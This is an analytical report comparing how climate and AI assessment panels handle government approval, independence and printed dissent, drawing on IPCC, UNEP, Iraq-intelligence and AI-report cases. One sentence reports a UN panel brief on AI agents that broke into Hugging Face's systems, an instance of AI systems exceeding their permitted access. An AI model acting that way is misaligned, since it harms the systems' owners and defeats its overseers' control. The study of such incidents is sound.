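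Governments write thousands of comments on the summaries and argue over them until Sunday night, which shows that they expect the summaries to matter. But they would do the same if summaries mattered only because journalists and other governments quote them. At most, these cases support the claim that approval makes it awkward for a government to attack the exact words its own delegates agreed to. They do not show that approval makes governments act on those words or binds later governments.

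### When governments cannot agree

A consensus rule can also leave a panel without an approved summary. This happened with the seventh edition of the Global Environment Outlook, the main report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The report has appeared roughly every five years since 1997, and governments had always approved a summary line by line. They called for the seventh edition in March 2022, and hundreds of scientists worked on it. In late October 2025, delegates met in Nairobi for five days but failed to approve the summary.

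AFP, a news agency that had seen the minutes, reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and that other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several others complained of "diversion attempts". Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, said that the United States had been quiet and stated its opposition only at the very end. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report, told the BBC that the Americans had skipped the meeting and joined by teleconference at the end to say they could not agree with most of the report (quoted in *EXPOSED*, a page by the campaign group Power Shift Africa). On either account, a government that took almost no part in drafting the summary could still help to block it.

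UNEP still published the full report of about 1,240 pages in December. The SDG Knowledge Hub also lists an executive summary and a set of key messages, so readers did get shorter versions, though governments had not approved them. Robert Watson could tell reporters that the world clearly had to eliminate fossil fuels over the coming decades, a much blunter statement than the delegates would have agreed to.

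The report did lose some official standing. At the UN Environment Assembly that month, governments could not agree on how to refer to it and left it out of their decision on UNEP's strategy, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Their joint declaration did welcome its launch, much as governments at Katowice had welcomed the "timely completion" of an approved report. The United States dissociated itself from everything the assembly decided. It's hard to say how much the missing approval mattered, because the governments that blocked the summary would probably have resisted any reference to the report's findings even if it had been approved.

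The IPCC's member governments have been arguing since January 2024 about when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, and they are still deadlocked. Many want the reports in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, says that adopting a timetable is usually a formality and names Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia, Kenya and South Africa as the main opponents of the proposed dates.

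Six meetings in a row ended without agreement. After the fifth, in March 2026, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said its formal decisions had been "more to postpone the decision making than they were to take decisions" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*). At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October, a contact group narrowed the choice to four options, which *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out.

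| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The last report would arrive in September 2028 under the fastest option and in July 2029 under the slowest. Governments have spent almost three years on this ten-month difference. Even on the fastest schedule, only the first report would appear before June 2028, when the technical part of the stocktake ends.

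Opponents of the faster options have a reasonable case. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so these options leave about three years at most for the whole job. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, calls this an unprecedented rush and says the link with the stocktake politicises the science. Climate Analytics replies that the whole cycle would last about six and a half years, much like the previous two. Both can be right, because they start counting at different points. Some governments also want more time to review the drafts before approving them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)*. This is a direct drawback of line-by-line approval, because governments that have to answer for every sentence need time to read it, and those with small staffs need the most.

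The dispute has also put the IPCC's funding at risk, because governments adopt its budget by consensus too. They agreed on money for 2027 only in early December 2026, at an online session after the Addis Ababa talks failed, and again put off the decision on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's later *Q&A* (2026) describes the budget as partial. Authors are now writing reports without knowing when they are due.

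### Keeping the comments without the veto

A panel that asks governments for comments without letting them block the text would probably keep many of the improvements, since the changes made before the plenary did the most for clarity and rigour. It would lose some of what the plenary adds, because authors can more easily ignore a written comment than a delegate who is holding up the meeting. Mach and colleagues suspect that this pressure is why the plenary brought so many more changes related to policy relevance.

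Written comments would still leave some bias. Crippa and Bayer found that countries with many academic authors had an advantage at the written stage. A panel could reduce this problem by giving each comment to someone from a different country and publishing every comment with the authors' replies. It could also invite comments from governments that rarely send any, since otherwise it will hear mainly from those with large ministries.

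A panel that wants full approval should decide beforehand what will happen if governments can't agree. It could announce, for example, that it will publish the authors' summary on a fixed date, with or without the governments' agreement. A government that wanted to influence the text would then have a reason to compromise, because blocking it would only leave the authors' version in place. Some governments might prefer that outcome, since they could say they had never agreed to the summary. But readers would at least get one on time.

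## How the international AI reports gain authority without government approval

The International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI can be published without any government agreeing to their text, so the people who run them need other ways to persuade ministers that the findings deserve attention. They rely on a mandate from governments, well-known scientists from many countries, and a promise that no outsider controls the text. Governments keep some influence, mostly over who takes part and what the experts may cover.

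### A summit mandate and a chair with the last word

The International AI Safety Report began at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU supported the plan, at first for only one year. According to Pouget and colleagues, the British government set the procedures by itself and gave full editorial control to the chair, Yoshua Bengio.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the current process. More than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists review early versions. A full draft then goes to senior academics, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN. More than 100 experts contribute in all. The nominees give "technical feedback only", and the writers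 use reviewers' comments "where appropriate". A nominee from China or Saudi Arabia can object to a sentence but cannot remove it, because Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

The report's authority therefore depends heavily on who took part. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The contributors also include people who disagree in public, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many predictions of rapid upheaval. A minister who cannot judge the science can still see that both camps were involved. But being listed as a contributor doesn't show that someone agrees with the findings, because a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the chair.

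Nine of the 14 people named in the report's secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The other five are at Mila, the research institute in Quebec where Bengio works. A government that dislikes the report could easily dismiss it as British, though the staffing doesn't show that British officials influenced the findings. The list of nominating countries includes China and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, although the American companies Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft.

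### A UN panel that governments appoint but do not edit

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General ran an open call and proposed a list, which the Assembly had to approve. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

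The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, complained that the selection lacked transparency, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing the member's close links with Russian state institutions.

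The American objection failed because the Assembly could decide by majority. Under a consensus rule like the IPCC's, the same objection could have stopped the panel from starting. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members despite their government's vote.

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, 17 weeks later. The IPCC's 2022 summary on mitigation took about as long just to go from complete draft to approved text. The comparison somewhat favors the UN panel, because its report is much shorter and its members present it as a starting point for wider consultation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that its members "exercised full discretion" over the content and that each promised to take no instructions from any government. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New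 York in May 2027.

The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the members could not choose to cover them. The members interpreted this as ruling out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Governments had therefore removed a major subject before the experts wrote anything. The panel explains the gap in a short section near the end of its report, whereas the IPCC's 2014 summary gave readers no sign that governments had cut figures from it.

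### What governments still control

Compared with the IPCC, governments have given up control over the wording of both AI reports but have kept other kinds of influence.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors | Governments nominate advisers but not writers | Governments may nominate candidates, and the General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
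| Scope | Governments help to set the questions | The Bletchley summit set the subject, and the chair's team has since narrowed it | The resolution sets it and excludes military uses |
| Money and staff | Governments agree on the budget by consensus | The UK supplies most of the secretariat | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary donations |
| Comments | Governments comment on drafts in writing | Nominees comment on a full draft | Governments can put their views to the co-chairs up to twice a year |
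| Text | Governments approve the summary line by line | No government approval | No government approval |

The UN panel's future also depends on governments. The General Assembly may decide in the session that opens in September 2027, about 17 months before the members' terms end, whether to continue the panel. The panel will publish its next annual report a few months before governments can vote. This timing could make members more cautious about offending large countries, even if no official ever sees a draft. The panel has published only one report so far, so it is too early to tell whether this has happened.

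The UN panel differs most from the other two in how it handles comments. The resolution gives governments no formal chance to review a draft. Written comments seem to have improved the IPCC's summaries, so the UN panel may be missing an easy way to improve its work.

### Independence that readers cannot check

When governments don't approve a text, readers have to trust the people who wrote it. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, says governments widely agree that the panel should be independent of the industry.

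Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for not publishing them. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of improper influence. They want the panel to publish each member's interests and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Fuller disclosure in July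 would have made such a story much less damaging.

The panel is also not fully independent of the UN. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, and officials from several UN agencies served as rapporteurs. As a safeguard, the three people who helped with editing and drafting answer to the panel on substance.

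In February, the British representative urged the UN panel's members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish them. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for those rules. Line-by-line approval has many faults, but it at least lets outsiders know who can change a sentence and how. The UN panel could offer the same clarity by publishing a few pages of rules.

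### What the reports have changed so far

Nobody seems to have systematically searched laws, summit declarations and parliamentary debates for signs of either report. The best-documented case is SB 53, a Californian law signed in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish safety information. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the law's public reporting provisions draw on the International AI Safety Report and on a report the state commissioned. Given its date, the law can only have drawn on the 2025 edition or the earlier interim version. This looks like instrumental use, but it's unclear what legislators would have written with the state's report alone.

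Tanner and colleagues also summarise a closed meeting in July where policy specialists said that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has affected how Chinese officials sort risks and which ones they track, which would be conceptual use. But the summary names neither the speakers nor the law, and Chinese drafters might have found similar categories elsewhere.

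The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report on the pace of progress, the weakness of current governance and the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers may have to act before good evidence exists. That phrase appears in the executive summaries of both reports. These citations document the safety report's influence on other experts rather than on a government.

The UN report had its first real test at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives attendance as 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. These figures measure attention to the event, and most of the ministers would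 presumably have come without a report.

Delegates also had little time to read the report, which came out on a Wednesday before the meeting began the following Monday. The meeting followed six months of consultations that had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority in the consultations was building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first. The panel's co-chairs presented the findings but declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. That call supports having a panel, but it doesn't show that the EU used any of the panel's findings.

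The dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs and no binding decisions. According to CADE, the summary highlights the need to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. This closely resembles one of the panel's headings, which describes the AI divide as "not just about access, but about capacity to influence" the technology's development. Although developing countries had been asking for a fair part in shaping AI long before July, the panel may have supplied the idea. CADE's list of recurring themes does not include the panel's main warning, that safeguards are falling behind AI's capabilities.

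Some specialists at the July meeting in Geneva thought the panel had helped extend the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security, while others found the talks abstract. Before the meeting, Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, had asked whether the UN's member states would act, in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). There is little sign yet that they have. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) still advised the organisers of the next dialogue to use the panel's work as a "scientific compass".

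So far, the older report has one fairly solid link to a law. The UN report has received plenty of attention but has had no documented effect on a decision. It is too early to call this a failure, because policy documents often cite research only after several years.

### Whether AI needs its own IPCC

Pouget and colleagues made the main case for involving governments more closely, following a July 2024 workshop held by the University of Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argued that negotiating a report is valuable in itself, because officials get to know the science and each other, and later meet again in other negotiations. They also feared that a UN panel of scientists working alone would have to cover so many subjects that its treatment of risk would suffer, and that it would still lack the legitimacy that governments' participation brings.

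The obvious objection to a government-approved report is that it would be slow. On the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years, an assessment begun when Pouget and colleagues published would arrive between 2029 and 2031. They proposed the separate yearly report on the most advanced systems for this reason, leaving the slow one to cover subjects on which evidence builds up gradually. The UN panel's list of open questions includes several that might suit the slow report, such as whether AI's help with individual tasks raises productivity across a whole economy. But that report would still need facts about what AI can do, and those could be years old by the time governments approved it.

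Pouget and colleagues admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since similar bodies had not gained the same standing and the IPCC itself had become more politicised. Robert Trager, a core contributor to their paper, helped to develop a version without a single-country veto. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that independent experts write a yearly report and send it to a council of 40 member states. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but the council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority.

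On a full council, an amendment would need 27 votes, so no single government could delete a sentence. A government's objection would be published beside the disputed text, which seems much better than removing the text without explanation. But 27 governments could still rewrite a finding against the experts' judgement, and 14 could withhold approval of the whole report, since that would also require a two-thirds vote.

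Oweke recalls that in the UN's negotiations, developing countries wanted a modest link through which governments could guide the panel, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any such link. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The best argument for some formal contact is Oweke's warning that findings produced in complete isolation from governments can become irrelevant to them.

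Approval is currently a poor way to provide that contact for AI. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and it opposed the panel's existence. A consensus rule would give it a veto over every sentence. A report without American backing may have little effect on the companies that matter most, as supporters of approval can argue, but a veto would not create American support. The experts would more likely have to choose between a weaker text and no approved text, as happened with UNEP's Global Environment Outlook.

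The evidence that governments feel bound by findings they have approved is also weak. A round of written comments would let them raise objections in weeks instead of years. The two-thirds council is a stronger alternative to the current system, and it would make most sense if governments began to ignore the UN panel because they had no part in its reports.

### Two reports with one chair

Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members of the panel. Pouget and colleagues had recommended some overlap, such as shared advisers, experts or staff, so that the UN could draw on the safety report's technical depth. They also warned that too much overlap could slow the independent safety report or make the UN's process less inclusive.

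In principle, the two reports divide the work sensibly. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN panel. The UN report covers benefits, human rights, languages and the gap between rich and poor countries. An official who wants to know about AI in schools should start with the UN report, and one worried about biological weapons should start with the safety report.

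The division is already blurring. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN report gives most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. In September, the panel published its first short brief on a single issue, which dealt with AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face's systems (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The danger that people will lose control of AI is a central subject of the safety report. The panel had good reason to respond to such a serious incident, but governments that wanted more on inequality or language may wonder why this came first.

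Overlap has advantages. Participants in the July meeting thought that international forums were converging on the same set of AI risks, partly because of these two reports, and officials waste less time when experts use the same terms. But a minister may treat the reports as two independent confirmations of the same finding. When the UN panel describes the evidence dilemma, it cites a report by its own co-chair. Its reference list also includes the 2026 safety report twice, as numbers 10 and 21, so a reader skimming the citations might count it as two sources. Any scandal or political attack involving Bengio would also affect both reports.

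Some differences between the reports may also look like contradictions. The safety report, published in February, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The UN report, published in July, says that more than a billion use conversational AI weekly. Both can be right, because the dates and definitions differ, but an adviser preparing for a debate may not know which figure to use. The two teams could prevent much of this confusion with a shared page that explains such differences and shows which findings in one report rest on the other.

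## How panels reach consensus and report dissent

Experts who can publish without governments' approval still have to settle disagreements among themselves, and some ways of doing this leave no trace in the text. If 40 experts accept a sentence only after removing everything in dispute, it looks the same as one they all agreed on from the start. A policymaker may not know that there was a dispute, let alone what it was about.

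### Six ways to finish a disputed paragraph

Suppose a panel of 12 has to estimate what share of a country's office jobs AI will eliminate within five years. Nine members expect 1 to 3 per cent. The other three expect 10 to 15 per cent, because they think companies will reorganise whole departments around AI. All 12 have read the same studies, and another day of discussion won't change anyone's mind.

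| Method | What the report might say | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording | "AI may eliminate some office jobs." | Very little, since either group could have written it |
| Wider range | "AI will eliminate 1 to 15 per cent of office jobs." | The panel is uncertain, but not that it is split |
| Omission | Nothing | Nothing, and some readers will assume there is no problem |
| Majority finding with a minority statement | "Nine members expect 1 to 3 per cent. Three expect 10 to 15 per cent, because..." | How the panel divided, and why |
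| Named footnote | "1 to 3 per cent", with a footnote in which one member gives a higher figure | Who disagrees, if the reader looks at the footnote |
| General disclaimer | "1 to 3 per cent", with a note at the front that members need not endorse every point | Somebody may disagree with something |

A minister who reads the wide range may well plan for something near the middle, perhaps 8 per cent, which none of the 12 experts expects. The softer wording avoids that mistake but is useless for planning. Only the minority statement shows that the dispute comes from different views of how companies will reorganise, which officials could investigate. It also takes the most space, so a panel has room for it only when a disagreement might change a decision.

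Panels can also narrow a claim instead of weakening it. *Processes* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), a collection of chapters on how the IPCC works, includes an example from the anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly. In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a headline about human influence on the climate. The compromise was to replace "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", because human influence on those three was beyond doubt. Saudi Arabia then accepted the sentence. A 12-member panel on AI and jobs could likewise write that all its members expect AI to eliminate at least 1 per cent of office jobs, and then explain where they disagree.

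Readers usually have to guess which method a panel used. In the same collection, the geographer Mike Hulme notes that even people who have taken part in the IPCC's work describe its consensus differently. Some call it the lowest common denominator of what scientists believe, while others say it captures the full range of expert opinion. In its guidance for its latest assessment, the IPCC asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" but did not explain how.

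### The ice that the sea-level range left out

The IPCC's 2007 assessment is a well-documented case of omission. Its physical-science summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticised what the range covered. According to long extracts published by Grist, the range included the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea at an increasing rate. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

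Scientists had good reason to worry about this. In early 2002, a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Computer models at the time could not simulate the collapse or how the shelf had held back the glaciers.

The IPCC's 2001 assessment treated the West Antarctic ice sheet as stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain figure for its contribution to sea level rise after that. The 2007 assessment gave no figure for either period. Its range for total sea level rise by 2100 was narrower than the 2001 range, and the upper end was lower. Scientists had become less sure about the ice, but an official comparing the numbers in the two summaries would have thought they were more sure and less worried.

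O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out how this happened. Climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted the main passages with comments in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). The IPCC's authors said the main cause was that new observations had discredited the models before anyone had better ones. New writing teams and a new division of chapters made it harder to agree on a replacement. No interviewee mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. In a separate volume on climate impacts, the IPCC (2007) said the failure of the models left "no generally agreed basis for projection".

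The IPCC report labelled the range in its table of sea-level projections as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and stated in the text that there was no consensus on how large these might be. But people who quote a number usually leave out its label. A climate scientist complained to IEEE Spectrum that the writer Bjørn Lomborg was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal, while the warning about the models was somewhere else in the report. A sea wall designed for the middle of the range will be too low if the ice moves quickly.

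Researchers disagree about whether the search for consensus caused the omission. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought it had encouraged the IPCC authors to set aside what they could not agree on. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* the following January, called several of the group's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The later interviews support the letter on this point, even though Oppenheimer helped to write the interview study. But an official who relied on the range was equally misinformed whether the IPCC authors had felt pressure to agree or had no number they trusted.

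The physical-science authors had alternatives. On climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles), they had printed the whole spread of conflicting estimates. The group writing about impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated how confident it was. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the physical-science authors could have published the competing figures and said plainly that they disagreed. Critics with quite different complaints about the IPCC recommend much the same approach. Curry, who thinks the IPCC has often been overconfident, would also include rough calculations and explain what had changed since the last report. Oppenheimer and colleagues, who feared that the IPCC was understating the danger, wanted it to draw on experts' own estimates when models fail.

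Something similar had happened with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected its depletion with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out another type of reaction, which most researchers had dismissed. In 1985, a report revealed the hole over Antarctica, which the missing reactions were later found to explain. Some scientists had been concerned about these reactions, but assessments had generally played them down.

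People remember both cases because the missing process turned out to be important. Most ideas that a majority of experts reject presumably come to nothing, and a report that listed them all would be unreadable. A sensible test for including one is how much damage would result if the majority were wrong. Five metres of sea level rise clearly passes, even if only a few panel members think a rapid collapse is plausible. The IPCC's later guidance on improbable but severe outcomes was a step in this direction.

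### Where the dissent on Iraq's weapons stood

American intelligence agencies regularly print their disagreements. The best-known example is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, which Congress received days before voting on whether to authorise war. The government later declassified the summary, the US intelligence community's *Key Judgments* (2002). Its first paragraph says that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The next sentence, in brackets, directs readers to an alternative view at the end of the summary.

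That view came from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). In two paragraphs, INR said the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon. The other agencies relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they thought were for machines that enrich uranium. INR said the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, citing the quantities involved, the way Iraq tested them and how little it did to keep the purchases secret.

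Other dissents appeared beside the claims they disputed. The Department of Energy's view that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme appeared in brackets after the majority's judgement. The list of findings on drones included a statement from the Air Force's intelligence director, who did not agree that Iraq was building them mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

One of INR's doubts was much harder to find. On page 24, the estimate said that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and a refined form of it, and described reports of attempts to buy them in Africa. INR considered these claims "highly dubious", but said so on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes.

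Few members of Congress got that far. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org compares two counts. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004, citing aides who looked after the classified copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. But 22 senators, less than a quarter of the Senate, told *The Hill* in 2007 that they had read the whole 92-page document. Jackson suspects some of them were too embarrassed to admit they hadn't.

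These counts, which people often cite to show that senators missed the dissent, show this only for the doubts about uranium. INR's main objection was in the summary, so senators who read only that should have seen it, assuming the five pages were the *Key Judgments*, which seems likely. Neither count shows how many senators read even the summary.

It is also unclear how much difference it would have made if more legislators had read the full estimate. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, found it "pocked with dissent" and said reading it led him to vote against the war. Jackson doubts that many others would have followed. INR itself saw signs of at least a limited nuclear effort, and its statement did not dispute the claim, also wrong, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* adds that Vice President Dick Cheney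 was already asserting that Iraq had such weapons before the agencies finished the estimate.

The public had no chance to see the dissents. The unclassified version of the estimate, which the CIA published that same month, left out the objections of INR, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). Where agencies had disagreed, it reported what "most analysts" believed. It also dropped the box of confidence levels and removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five findings, so that they read as facts. Officials told Senate investigators they removed these words "purely for stylistic reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

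Readers can infer from "most analysts" that a minority disagreed, but not who was in it. On a question like this, it is much more useful to know who disagrees than how many. The Department of Energy employed the technical experts who had judged that the tubes were a poor fit for enriching uranium. The Air Force's dissent came from the agency mainly responsible for analysing drone technology. When President George W. Bush cited the threat from Iraqi drones in a televised speech that October, viewers who turned to the public report would not have learned that the government's own specialists disagreed.

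An AI panel may face the same problem. If 37 of 40 members agree on how easily someone could misuse AI to make a pathogen, but the three who disagree are the panel's only biologists, the count will mislead readers unless the report discloses the dissenters' expertise. The public version of the Iraq estimate kept the disputed claims but omitted the objections, so the panel's report needs to include the dissent and the dissenters' expertise in every layer that contains the finding.

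### Who may dissent, and where

Among the bodies compared earlier, rules on dissent vary a great deal.

| Body | Who has to agree | How disagreement can appear in print |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, on every sentence of the summary | Minority reports on the summary, which are rare |
| US National Academies | Every author | The review guidelines mention no minority statements |
| US National Intelligence Estimates | The heads of the agencies | Agencies state their own view by name, as in 2002 |
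| International AI Safety Report | The chair decides after seeking consensus | Footnotes or an appendix, for government nominees |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The members, by "broad consensus" | A general disclaimer |

The US National Academies have the strictest requirement for consensus. Their review guidelines require every author to be satisfied with a draft before it goes to outside reviewers, and to approve the revised version before its release, so readers can assume that every author accepted the text. Such a report also represents the position of the National Academies, as the front matter of *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) explains. But requiring unanimity lets one author delay a report by holding out over a sentence, which gives the others a strong reason to soften that sentence.

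Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides what the report will say. Panel members then see a near-final version and can ask for their differing views to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

Only the nominees on the advisory panel have the option of noting dissent, not the writers or the senior advisers. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, both senior advisers to the 2026 edition, disagree about AI more sharply than most of the nominees probably do. Under these rules, neither would have the right to say in the report that he thought a finding was wrong. The government wrote the rules for the interim and full versions of the first report. A UK government web page updated in July 2025 still describes the option of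 noting dissent, but it is unclear whether the same procedure governed the 2026 edition.

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), is the only edition known to contain recorded objections. There are two, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, and they appear after the conclusion, on page 86, under the heading "Differing views". Besides complaining about the negative tone, he asked for later editions to assess AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the lack of material on human-rights assessments a significant omission. He did not dispute any findings, so his objections are useful to the chair but give a policymaker no reason to doubt any particular claim.

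The full report from January 2025 and the 2026 edition list no page for dissent in their contents, so any later dissent would have to be in a footnote. The contributors probably hadn't all come to agree, since *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reports that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major", about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Its disclaimer is blunter than the one Bengio and colleagues used in 2026, because it lacks the word "necessarily", but neither identifies who disagrees with what.

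The report does better at describing disagreement among researchers generally, which its rules require it to do. The interim report's executive summary says that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others consider extremely rapid progress possible or even likely. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* covered this split and what the experts agreed on, but did not mention the Irish objections at the back of the report.

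The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Yet the opening pages of its preliminary report address disagreement among the panel's own members only in a disclaimer, which states that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The table of contents lists no section for dissent.

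A disclaimer like this lets 40 people publish within months without arguing over every word, and it protects a member whose colleagues at home object to a sentence. But it applies equally to every line of the report, so a minister can't tell whether one member disliked a phrase about education or 15 members rejected the main warning about safeguards. The panel could fix this, without giving anyone a veto, by letting any member add a short signed statement that is printed beside a specific finding.

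### Whether printed dissent weakens a report

Panels understandably fear that readers will seize on any dissent they print. A government that wants to delay action can quote the dissenter, much as Britain used scientific uncertainty over acid rain. Unanimity also helps politicians who want to act. Hulme quotes Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, who in 2009 cited the conclusion of 4,000 scientists and called it "intellectually dishonest" to present their consensus as an unfolding debate.

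This rests on a belief that trained people who apply the same rules to the same evidence ought to reach the same conclusion, so any remaining disagreement suggests bias or a lack of effort. Hulme finds this belief in the foreword to the IPCC's first physical-science report, where John Houghton acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate" but called the report authoritative because of the high degree of consensus. Many of the IPCC's critics share the belief and think a single dissenting scientist is enough to discredit the whole assessment, which makes a panel easy to attack if it bases its authority on unanimity.

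The belief also seems to be wrong. Hulme cites an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which groups of similarly qualified experts received the same data and reached quite different conclusions. If competent people can disagree in this way, a panel need not be ashamed to print a minority view.

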